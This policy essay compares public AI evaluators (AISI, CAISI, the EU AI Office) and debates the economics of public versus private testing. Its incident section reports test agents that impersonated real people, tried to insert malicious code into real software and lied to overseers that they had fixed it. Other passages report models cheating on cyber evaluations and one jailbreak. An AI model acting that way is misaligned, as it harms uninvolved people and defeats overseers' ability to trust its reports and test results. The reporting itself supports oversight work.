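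## How have public evaluators performed so far?

AISI has money and technical staff, but it cannot compel developers to do anything. The AI Office can, but it has had its full powers only since August 2026. CAISI is part of the government with the most influence over the leading developers, but it has little money and no permanent director.

| | AISI | CAISSI | AI Office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
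| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Can demand access to models on the EU market |
| Money and staff | About £66 million a year and over 100 technical experts | $10 million a year | About 140 staff planned in 2024, many of them not technical |
| Publication | Frequent results and methods | Guidance, but no new evaluation reports | Mainly rules and guidance |
| Answers to | British ministers | The Commerce Department and, informally, the White House | The European Commission |
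| Power over a release | None | None | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

### Money and staff

AISI received £240 million from the British government in 2025 and spends about £66 million a year, according to *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint. On 24 October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That would cover almost two years of spending at the present rate. A separate £100 million will pay for a new national laboratory to detect and track biological threats.

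In the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, says that AISI has over a hundred technical experts. Brundage and colleagues doubted that governments could compete with private salaries, and AISI is some evidence against them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with bringing top technical people into government for lower pay than companies offer.

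CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story. If one technical employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, that pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. By the estimates that Stein and colleagues collected, running two kinds of intensive test on ten models a year would take 17 to 170 full-time staff. AISI is well inside that range, and CAISI is near the bottom.

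A small budget can also distort results. Evaluators normally limit how much computing an AI agent may use during a test, and AISI found that raising this limit changes both the agent's measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. An evaluator that cannot afford long runs may therefore underestimate what a model can do.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. AISI's leadership has changed too, though less abruptly. Adam Beaumont was its director in December 2025, and Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell signed a letter as its directors in November 2026.

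When the European Commission set up the AI Office in 2024, it planned for about 140 staff. They include lawyers, economists and administrators, and many work on promoting AI or on other parts of the AI Act. The number available to evaluate a frontier model is therefore much smaller.

### Technical results

AISI has the longest published record of the three. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report drew on two years of tests of more than 30 models, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The report combined the results into general trends, so it is little help in choosing between two models. AISI also publishes results for individual models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview.

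Some of AISI's most useful findings are about how to test models. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that finds a way around a task can score well without having the ability the task was meant to measure, so evaluators have to read what the model did as well as count its successes. AISI also gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations. Other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States.

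The Zero Energy test shows what AISI can do well and how quickly the results go out of date. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), published on 1 December, says that the simulated network had no planted route to success. GPT-6.2 Astra still completed all 12 of its runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 runs that an unrelated fault did not interrupt. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

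Twelve runs are enough to draw a fairly strong conclusion. The lowest true success rate s that would still give 12 successes in 12 runs at least 5% of the time solves

s¹² = 0.05

which gives about 78%. GPT-6.2 Astra's success was therefore very unlikely to be luck, at least under these conditions.

However, the test differed from a real attack because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and no human team was defending the network. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models did original research that AISI had not seen before. But the misconfigured router made the task easier, so the result may overstate the models' ability. AISI plans to correct the misconfiguration and test two starting positions, one inside the network and one outside.

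AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A successful run typically cost $168, a tiny amount compared with the cost of five months of work on the network. A public evaluator that wants to measure the next model therefore has to spend most of its money on people who build tests, and it probably needs several tests in development at once.

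CAISI has produced less than AISI, and much of its best-known work is joint. The two bodies tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in 2024. In July 2026 they found that Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, trailed the leading American closed models in cyber ability. CAISI has a duty to defend American interests, so AISI's part in the work makes this finding more credible.

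The Kimi K3 test also required no permission, because anyone can download an open-weight model. Public bodies can test such models freely once the weights are released, but by then nobody can recall them. AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber ability by six to ten months through most of 2025, and by four to seven months as of mid-2026.

The AI Office has published no comparable series of tests, but the EU, like Britain and the United States, belongs to a network of public institutes from ten jurisdictions. The network finished its first guidance on good evaluation practice in July, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

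### An incident during AISI's own tests

In July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing for cyber skills acted against real people and organisations without authorisation. AISI described their actions as sustained. According to GlobalCapital's opinion article *The UK needs better AI governance*, AISI had given unreleased models live internet access. Agents running models including Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol posed as real people and tried to get malicious code into real software. When someone asked one agent about this, it falsely said it had made a mistake and already fixed it.

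Evaluators have a reason to connect agents to the internet, because a closed simulation may omit tools and information a real attacker would use. But the people these agents approached had not agreed to take part in a government experiment. This happened in the same month as OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, so moving a dangerous test from a company to a public body does not by itself make it safe.

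AISI found the incident itself and published a report on it. On 1 October it described changes to its test security and the work that remained. Three weeks later it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted an attack through the software supply chain. AISI did its Zero Energy runs with the internet off and its September test of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation.

AISI has a good record of disclosure, but it wrote all of these accounts itself, as OpenAI wrote the main account of its own breach. The incident practices that CAISSI and two other American agencies issued in October would go further. They advise organisations that evaluate powerful agents to have outside auditors check their containment, and to start or resume tests only when senior leaders accept the risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. This advice does not depend on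 whether the evaluator is public or private, and a government could reasonably require its own institute to follow it.

### The narrower remit of 2025

When the British government renamed AISI in February 2025, it said the institute would concentrate on serious security risks and not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In its review of that year, AISI welcomed "a clearer, more focused remit".

Concentrating on cyber and biological risks probably helped AISI, because testing for them needs rare skills, secure facilities and contact with the intelligence services, and an institute of a hundred or so experts cannot cover everything. AISI had already argued in 2024 that state bodies have unique expertise in risks to national security. But the government moved AISI away from bias while developers were also reporting less about it. If somebody funds them, outside researchers can study bias well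 without privileged access, so the loss is less serious than it would be for classified work.

AISI continued some of its work on society after the change. Besides its persuasion research, it has studied how much AI speeds up common office tasks, whether models identify themselves as AI when asked, and how the wording of a question makes flattering answers more likely. It also funds research by others through its Alignment Project, which announced 60 grants in February 2026. By then, British and foreign backers had committed £27 million to the project. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, however, advise AISI against becoming a research funder because they think its technical staff should do only what others cannot.

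### Access that others can withdraw

AISI tests models before release because developers let it. The events of autumn 2026 showed that it also depends on the American government.

In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States. De Zoete told a parliamentary committee that AISI did not have the model, though it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

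CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reports that the stated reason was to secure American systems before partners received the models. The concern is plausible when a model is good at finding weaknesses in software. An American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri date the return of access to 17 days later. On 12 October, Narayan said that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name the others, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The White House request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so a test of a Google model does not prove that those two had restored access. The December results are better evidence that OpenAI had, because AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber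 safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do.

Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. Narayan conceded that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" must be realistic about how permanent any arrangement is. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he also said keeping the access had taken weeks of work with the American government and the developers.

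A British law could make access to a model a condition of selling it in Britain. That would deal with a developer that preferred not to cooperate, but it would have done little about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering in Britain. If the US government had forbidden a developer to share a model that British law required it to share, the company would probably have delayed its British launch. A country without a frontier developer of its own therefore needs diplomacy to secure the access that a law can't.

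### The American testing framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It set up a voluntary framework for testing whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. A White House official said the government had completed the framework by its deadline (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 4 August 2026).

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the process. A small group of national-security officials writes classified tests of cyber ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model's results make it a "covered frontier model". If they do, the government asks the developer for access to the model for up to 30 days before it goes to "trusted partners", selected organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get the model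 early.

Thirty days is longer than most private evaluators get, and testers with security clearances can use classified knowledge. But the framework covers only cyber capabilities, so it does not replace tests for biological weapons or loss of control.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, and that no outside expert can catch mistakes. The order also has no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, although early access to a powerful model could be worth a lot to a company. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres assess models before the agencies decide, and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. The centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they do not depend on developers for money.

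The federation admits that an extra assessor would take time. The public would still be unable to see the results, because the centres would work inside the same system of secrecy. But it would be an improvement, since people outside the NSA could at least tell its director that a test was faulty.

It is hard to say how voluntary the framework is. Earlier in 2026 the American government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer that has seen this may hesitate to refuse a government request, even one that isn't binding. The government can therefore get much of what a compulsory system would provide without giving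 developers the published rules and rights of appeal that such a system normally includes.

### CAISSI and the White House

CAISSI stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. It continued its other work. It helped issue the October practices on incidents, and its partner Scale AI published the DualChem benchmark.

CAISSI's silence makes it hard to judge. It may still be testing models and passing the results to officials, or it may have lost the people who did the work. Some results may also be too sensitive to release. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls and publishes the data. Unlike crash data, the full details of a dangerous-capability test could help an attacker, but AISI has shown that a public body can leave them out and still publish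 the test's main results and limits.

More recently, officials asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. The White House did not answer specific questions about the claim. The halt in publication had apparently begun earlier, so the new arrangement probably did not cause it.

Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped to see nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions. An official who disliked a particular company could also use a test against it. Outsiders could not detect either problem without published results.

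A body with $10 million and an acting director has little influence inside a large government, and supporters of the arrangement think that closeness to the president could bring it attention and perhaps money. Developers may also take a warning more seriously if the White House backs it. OpenAI had already asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

These benefits would not require a secret or informal reporting line. The White House could receive every result the day CAISSI finishes it, while Congress sets the budget and requires a public summary by a fixed date. The president may also lose interest, so presidential attention is a poor basis for tests that take months to build.

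AISI is not independent of politicians either, since it is part of a government department. In late November its directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, and at his request they published the letter as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they said AI's abilities could outgrow people's ability to control it, but that they were "highly uncertain". They also said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

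The letter was frank, but it suited a prime minister who wanted an international agreement on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20. A finding that embarrassed the government would be a better test of independence, and AISI's report on its own agents comes closest to that. AISI also needs the goodwill of the developers it criticises. The public cannot tell whether this has ever led it to soften a report, though its September report on GPT-6 Astra suggests it is willing to publish unwelcome results.

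### What the AI Office can demand

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

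The Commission's powers to enforce the duties began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office does most of the work on its behalf.

| Power | What it allows | Main condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request information | Demand documents, test results and answers by a deadline | The request must give its legal basis and purpose, and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers |
| Evaluate a model | Test the model through its normal interface or with deeper access, including source code | The information received is not enough to judge compliance, or the office is investigating a systemic risk |
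| Order measures | Require the developer to comply or to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | An order to reduce a risk must follow an evaluation that raised a serious and substantiated concern |
| Impose a fine | Charge up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

The European Commission can fine a developer for giving a false answer to a binding request, even if the developer's model is safe. For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, the largest fine would be €600 million, about two hundred times the top penalty in Illinois. Neither AISI nor CAISI has a comparable power, though a company that gave AISI a false answer might lose some goodwill.

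Enforcement normally starts with a binding request for information. The request can force a company to hand over what it already knows, but officials need technical knowledge to ask the right questions and notice what is missing from the answers, such as how hard the developer tried to get a higher score before reporting a low one.

By the start of December the AI Office had held these powers for four months, less time than AISI needed to build Zero Energy. It has therefore contributed to practice mainly through its rules so far, above all the code of practice. Its ability to carry a case through an evaluation, an order and a court challenge is still largely untested.

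The office's powers also have limits that more staff would not remove. The act does not require the office to approve a model before release, so the office may learn of a problem only once people are using it. The act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and a developer can avoid the rules by keeping a model out of Europe. The Commission also wants faster growth of European AI and good trade relations with the United States, and either aim could make it reluctant to act against a large American company.

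### Effects on developers' decisions

The institutes and their governments claim considerable influence. The British government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says AISI's work strengthens safeguards in real systems and "helps companies make risk‑aware deployment decisions". Cavanaugh and Camilleri repeat a claim from a government annual report that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. These statements come from people with a reason to make the institute look good, and outsiders cannot check most of them.

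Companies have confirmed that public evaluators' work led to some changes in their safeguards. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* notes that in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both described voluntary work with AISI and CAISI. OpenAI said that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. Anthropic said that it had redesigned part of its safeguards because of an attack the government teams found. These reports are stronger evidence than the institutes' own claims because, although a company gains some credit by appearing cooperative, it also has to admit a fault in its product.

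Evidence that an institute's findings changed a release decision is much weaker. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release and found that it made unauthorised attacks in simulation. OpenAI released the model anyway, and AISI published the result afterwards, on 28 September. OpenAI may have adjusted its safeguards in response, but there seems to be no public record of a developer cancelling or delaying a launch because of an AISI report. The clearest government effect on launches in 2026 came from the White House, which limited Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked for a delay to GPT-5.6.

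AISI's influence on its own government is easier to document, and informing governments is its purpose. Burnham cited its letter when he told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a tipping point. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he also asked developers to work with AISI and announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. After the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to take old systems offline and to treat any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

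AISI is also trying to influence developers through standards. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) argues that several risk management practices have fallen behind the models, especially because dangers now appear during development. AISI hopes that agreed practices will later feed into formal technical standards. It says it is not seeking to mandate requirements, so any effect will depend on companies following the advice voluntarily or a legislature making it law.

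### What legal power adds and what it may cost

In his October speech, Narayan said that Britain's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them, so in 1833 it created an inspectorate with four inspectors. He used this history to argue for expert institutions. Unlike AISI, however, those inspectors had a law to enforce.

British politicians have moved slowly towards giving it one. In August, Narayan told Reuters that the government would consider a law requiring testing before release if it seemed useful, according to ITPro's *Reports*. In October, he announced plans that included possible changes to a cybersecurity bill so that organisations would report serious AI incidents and near-misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies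 the effects of data and AI on society, objected that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes her as adding that even incident reporting might apply only to the victims of an incident.

In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went further. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British policy. It also lists independent verification of safety claims, controls on models that developers use internally, and a power to stop.

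The main argument for keeping access voluntary is that cooperative developers share more than the law could easily require. AISI has received unreleased models with their safeguards switched off and has tested the systems companies use to monitor their own agents. Developers' staff can explain an odd result in an hour, while a formal request might take weeks. If the same officials could later fine the company, its lawyers would probably want to approve every answer.

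An invented example shows how large that loss would have to be. Suppose an evaluator learns 10 units of useful information from each developer that cooperates freely. If four of five developers cooperate, it learns 40. If a law brings in the fifth but makes all five more guarded, so that each gives 8, it still learns 40. By this count, compulsion is worthwhile only if each developer holds back less than a fifth of what it would have shared freely. But some units matter more than others. If the developer that refuses is the most careless, its 8 units may matter more to the public than the 8 that the other four together hold back.

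There is little direct evidence on how guarded developers would become. The AI Office's powers are too new to provide any, and the companies that gave AISI generous access did so partly because they hoped to avoid stricter laws. A credible threat of legislation may therefore be part of why voluntary access works.

A legislature can also reduce this drawback. The AI Act lets the AI Office hold an informal dialogue with a developer before it sends a binding request, so officials can keep the legal power in reserve. The act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. Britain could divide the work similarly, with a separate regulator ordering access and imposing penalties while AISI runs the tests. Developers' engineers would then deal mostly with scientists who cannot fine them, although they would know that serious findings would go to the regulator.

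## Should the state only fill the gaps that others leave?

Theories of market failure start with what private actors leave undone, which can easily lead to the view that public bodies should do that work and nothing else. On this residual view, a public body should take up a function only if developers, firms and voluntary bodies supply too little of it, and only if the benefits of public action would exceed its costs, given the usual faults of public bodies. The public role should also shrink once others can do the work.

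The residual view also implies that the state should choose the least involved form of action that would work. If a disclosure rule would be enough, the government has no reason to pay for a test, and if a grant would get the test written, it has no reason to write one itself. Anyone who wants the state to do more has to show that doing less would not be enough.

### Temporary aid and subsidiarity

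The term "residual" comes from the study of welfare states. *Analysing Welfare State Variations* (Sainsbury, 1991) traces it to Harold Wilensky and Charles Lebeaux, who distinguished residual from institutional social welfare in 1958. Richard Titmuss, a British scholar of social policy, built on the distinction in 1974. In his residual model, the state gives temporary aid, such as a soup kitchen, when the market and the family have failed. In his institutional model, the state redistributes resources to make people more equal, for example through a health service open to everyone.

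Real countries fit the models only loosely. In Sainsbury's comparison of four welfare states in the early 1980s, Sweden and the Netherlands each spent around 40% of national output on social purposes. Britain spent far less overall but more than the Netherlands on public housing. A government can therefore fill only the gaps in one service while providing another generously, and it need not treat all eight functions of AI evaluation alike.

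Subsidiarity is an older idea with a similar result. In 1931, Pope Pius XI wrote that a larger association should not take over what a smaller one can do for itself. The EU treaties apply the principle to levels of government. In areas where it does not have exclusive powers, the EU acts only where member states cannot achieve the aim well enough on their own.

Under subsidiarity, the larger body should also help the smaller one, so a grant to a non-profit evaluator would be preferable to a public laboratory that replaced it. The principle is awkward to apply to developers, though, because Pius XI wanted to protect families, guilds and local communities, and a company whose chatbot has more than a billion weekly users is very different from these.

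### Who fills whose gap?

The residual view puts private and voluntary action first and the state last. Economists who study non-profits disagree about that order.

In *Toward a Theory of the Voluntary Non-Profit Sector in a Three-Sector Economy*, Weisbrod (1972) models seven voters who pay the same tax for each unit of a public service but want different amounts of it. If the voters are ranked from the least wanted to the most, majority rule leads the government to supply the amount the fourth voter wants. Voters 1 to 3 pay for more than they want. Voters 5 to 7 get less than they would willingly pay for, so they can move away, form a smaller government of their own, buy a private substitute or give money to a non-profit. In this model, non-profits fill the gap that government leaves, and the gap is widest where voters disagree most.

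Some of the history of AI evaluation fits this account. A few donors who worried about loss of control over AI began to pay for tests when most voters had no opinion about it. There are also examples of Weisbrod's private substitutes. A ship's owner who cannot rely on a lighthouse can buy radar, and a bank that cannot rely on public test results can test a model on its own tasks. The bank's own test suits it better than a shared test would, but does not help others.

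Salamon and Toepler (2015) argue in *Government–Nonprofit Cooperation* that voluntary bodies often respond first and the state steps in where they fall short, rather than the other way round. A handful of people can start a non-profit in weeks, while a government has to persuade the public, pass a law and set up a programme. Voluntary bodies typically fail in four ways, each of which corresponds to a strength of government.

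| Voluntary failure | What it means | Government's matching strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insufficiency | Donations are too small or unreliable | Taxation |
| Particularism | Donors favour some groups and neglect others | A duty to treat citizens equally |
| Paternalism | Help depends on what donors choose to give | Legal rights |
| Amateurism | Volunteers lack professional skills | Quality standards and steady pay |

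The first three apply fairly well to AI evaluation. A few philanthropic funders support much of the independent work, and their interests influence which risks are tested. Amateurism does not apply, because private evaluators employ some of the best specialists in the field.

METR's work began in 2022 and Britain founded its institute in late 2023, so voluntary action came first here, as Salamon and Toepler would expect. But that doesn't settle who should do the work now. If donors fund only what voters decline to fund, and the state does only what non-profits leave undone, each could wait for the other. Anyone who thinks the state should only fill gaps therefore needs a separate reason for putting it last.

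### Reasons to put the state last

Kenneth Arrow had concluded from his analysis of information that government or another body outside the profit system should pay for research. In *Information and Efficiency* (1969), Harold Demsetz replied that Arrow had compared a real market with an ideal government. He called this the "nirvana approach" and wanted economists to compare real institutions with one another. *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), a chapter from the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank, likens Arrow to a skating judge who watches the first contestant and gives the prize to the second without watching the second perform.

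Demsetz identified three fallacies in this way of thinking. People assume that public provision would work better. They call a market inefficient for lacking something that would cost more to supply than it is worth. They also blame institutions for ordinary human traits, such as carelessness among the insured, that would survive any reform. On this reasoning, the absence of a test for some rare AI failure does not by itself prove that the market is inefficient, because writing the test might cost more than the failure would.

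This is good advice, but it doesn't make the state a last resort. Under Demsetz's method, it is also a mistake to compare a real government with ideal private auditors, and he did not claim that markets are always better. The invented water-supply test costs 10 and is worth 44, so if a government can collect the 10 through taxes at little extra cost, the comparison favours the government.

Charles Wolf, an economist at the RAND Corporation, tried to develop a theory of government failure as systematic as the theory of market failure. In *A Theory of “Non-Market Failure”*, Wolf (1978) holds that a market's shortcomings are a necessary but not sufficient reason for public action. Public output is hard to measure, a single agency usually produces it, and no reliable mechanism ends failed activities. Politicians also gain more from announcing a programme than from making it work.

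Agencies therefore invent their own measures of success, which Wolf calls "internalities". In 1972, the head of the US Navy told commanders to spend more money quickly, because underspending might reduce the next year's budget. The Postal Service paid postmasters according to how many employees, branches or trucks they had. An AI institute that judged itself by the number of models tested would have a similar incentive to run many easy tests and avoid difficult ones.

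Wolf lists three other kinds of government failure: needlessly rising costs, unforeseen side effects and an unfair distribution of power or benefits. CAISSI's leadership troubles and missing reports show that public evaluators can fail too. But Wolf says that, in general, nobody can tell in advance whether the market or the government will fail worse. His theory of failure also covers universities and other non-market bodies, so it applies to the non-profit evaluators that a residualist might prefer.

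Regulatory capture is the best-known danger. In a 1971 article, George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Suppose a lax testing standard saves each of five developers $100 million and costs 250 million people $4 each in extra risk. The public loses twice what the developers gain, but hardly anybody will lobby over $4. Large developers may also welcome strict rules, such as an expensive test that smaller rivals cannot afford.

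The risk of regulatory capture is a good reason to limit an agency's discretion and publish its results. It is a weaker reason to rely on private evaluators, because a developer that can choose and pay its evaluator already has influence over it.

The shortage of experts is a stronger argument for having the state fill only the gaps that others leave. When a public institute hires a virologist who knows how to test AI models, a private evaluator may lose one. The public gains only if the virologist is more useful in the new job, so a government should not use scarce experts for benchmark runs that a contractor could do just as well.

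### When public tests replace private ones

A public body may also pay for tests that developers would have bought anyway. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) analyses this problem, which economists call crowding out. In its model, people choose how much to contribute to a shared good given what others contribute, and a small transfer of wealth among the contributors leaves total contributions unchanged. A later review, *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, credits Peter Warr with the first version of this result, in 1983.

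Take two developers with a budget of 30 each. Both benefit from all the safety testing that anyone does, and both want money for other things. Suppose that each tries to maximise

(money left) × (total testing)

A developer does best by spending on tests until the money it has left equals the total amount of testing. Without a government, each developer spends 10 and keeps 20, and together they produce 20 units of testing. The table shows what happens when a government adds testing.

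| Who pays for public tests | Public testing | Each developer's own testing | Total testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Taxpayers | 10 | 6.7 | 23.3 |
| A levy of 5 on each developer | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| A levy of 15 on each developer | 30 | 0 | 30 |

When taxpayers spend 10 units on testing, developers cut their own spending on it by a combined 6.7. Two-thirds of the public money therefore subsidises the companies, and only a third pays for more testing.

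A levy on developers ends the subsidy, but a small levy adds no testing. If each developer pays 5 to the government, it spends 5 less on its own tests, so the government only replaces testing the developers would have done themselves. The total rises once the levy is larger than what the developers would have spent voluntarily. At 15 each, it reaches 30, the amount the two would have chosen under a binding agreement.

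The result changes if a third developer tests nothing and gets no benefit from anyone else's tests. Taking the 10 from that company has the same effect on testing as taking it from taxpayers, and the total rises to 23.3. A levy therefore works best when it falls on companies that now contribute nothing, or when it pays for tests that no company would have run. A government can also prevent crowding out directly by forbidding developers to cut their own testing.

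Stein and colleagues recommend funding public institutes and outside auditors through both general taxation and industry fees. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already recovers nearly all its budget from the companies it licenses, and industry fees supply almost half of the Food and Drug Administration's budget. If AI companies had $100 billion in annual revenue, a 0.1% levy would raise $100 million, ten times CAISI's budget. The legislature should set the rate for several years at a time, because officials who had to renegotiate it with developers whenever money ran short would have a reason to please those developers.

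The model probably overstates crowding out for AI. It treats public and private tests as perfect substitutes, but a developer cannot replace a test that uses state secrets, and no public institute would check every fault that annoys paying customers. Weisbrod noted that extra provision in one sector displaces an equal amount in another only if the good is purely collective. In laboratory games, people cut their contributions by less than the model predicts, perhaps because they get satisfaction from contributing. Barbieri and Malueg show that when people don't know one another's circumstances, crowding out can be less than, equal to or more than one for one.

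In *Crowding Out in Public Goods with a Provision Point Technology*, Hall compared groups that would get nothing if their voluntary contributions fell short with groups in which a government would then tax everyone to provide the good. The promise of a backup reduced voluntary contributions. This is a problem for residualists in particular, because a state that announces it will do whatever developers leave undone gives them a reason to leave more undone. A residual policy can therefore create some of the gaps it later fills. The effect would be weaker if developers knew they would be billed for the work.

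### Three alternatives

Residualists, who think the state should only fill the gaps that others leave, and people who want a larger public role mostly disagree about what a public evaluator should do once a good private one exists. Few supporters of a larger role want the state to do everything.

| View | When a public body should act | What it does once a good private evaluator exists |
| --- | --- | --- |
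| Residual role | When others fail and it can do better | Withdraws or only supervises |
| Partnership | When public and private bodies have different strengths | Keeps working beside it |
| Primary public responsibility | Whenever a test is critical to safety | Keeps the critical tests and contracts out others |
| Market shaping | Early enough to influence what companies build | Goes on setting terms and directing demand |

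Partnership follows from the four voluntary failures, and Salamon and Toepler report that it is already normal. By the early 2000s, federal employees directly carried out only 5% of the US government's activity, while grants, contracts, loans, insurance and similar tools made up most of the rest. In several European countries often associated with state welfare, non-profit sectors were large and received 60–70% of their income from government.

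Two evaluators can also check each other. If each has a 60% chance of finding a dangerous fault, and their chances are independent, the risk that both miss it is

0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

One evaluator alone would miss a problem 40% of the time. A second evaluator can catch some of what the first misses, but not if both use the same methods and have the same blind spots. A public body should therefore encourage different approaches, even though shared software such as AISI's Inspect makes results easier to compare.

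Partnership is also hard to manage. Salamon and Toepler warn that when governments work through outsiders, those outsiders end up making decisions about public money and authority, and officials have to negotiate with people they cannot command. A residualist would add that a second evaluator takes up the time of scarce experts. That objection is persuasive when the evaluation is a routine benchmark, but much less so when it tests for a fault that could kill thousands of people.

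The second alternative gives public bodies the main responsibility for safety-critical tests, as Stein and colleagues propose. They argue in part that a public body builds competence by carrying out audits, so it should run the critical ones even where a private firm could.

Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) makes a related case for a permanent public testing institute, although it would keep testing voluntary. It argues that only a government agency can bring all the relevant companies and experts together. Its precedent is facial recognition, where NIST has since 2017 tested algorithms that companies submit and ranked them by how accurately they identify people of different ages, sexes and racial backgrounds. Vendors could measure their own accuracy, but buyers needed a common test to compare vendors.

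Brookings also recounts the American institute's 2024 test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had its own testers, so a strict residualist might have seen no gap. Yet the institute got past the model's safeguards with methods that anyone could find online. A residualist can reasonably reply that the gap was the lack of an independent check, but then officials sometimes have to do the work before they can know whether there was a gap.

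Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, thinks governments create markets and give them direction, as well as repairing them. In her 2013 book *The Entrepreneurial State*, she argues that public agencies paid for the riskiest early work behind the internet, satellite navigation and touch screens, years before private investors arrived. She also thinks the public should share in the rewards of such investment.

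In *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, Kim (2026) contrasts the history of AI with that of the internet. The US Defense Department funded ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and federal agencies defined its protocols, so the state still understood the foundations when companies entered the field. Private firms built the foundations of today's AI, and industry produced nearly 90% of the notable models released in 2024. Kim thinks governments have lost influence over the technology and no longer know where it is going, although she adds that its developers do not fully know either.

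A government could start to shape this market as a customer. If public agencies bought only models that an independent evaluator had tested, they would create demand for evaluation before any failure occurred. They could also fund better methods of inspecting a model's internals, in the hope that developers would then build models that are easier to inspect.

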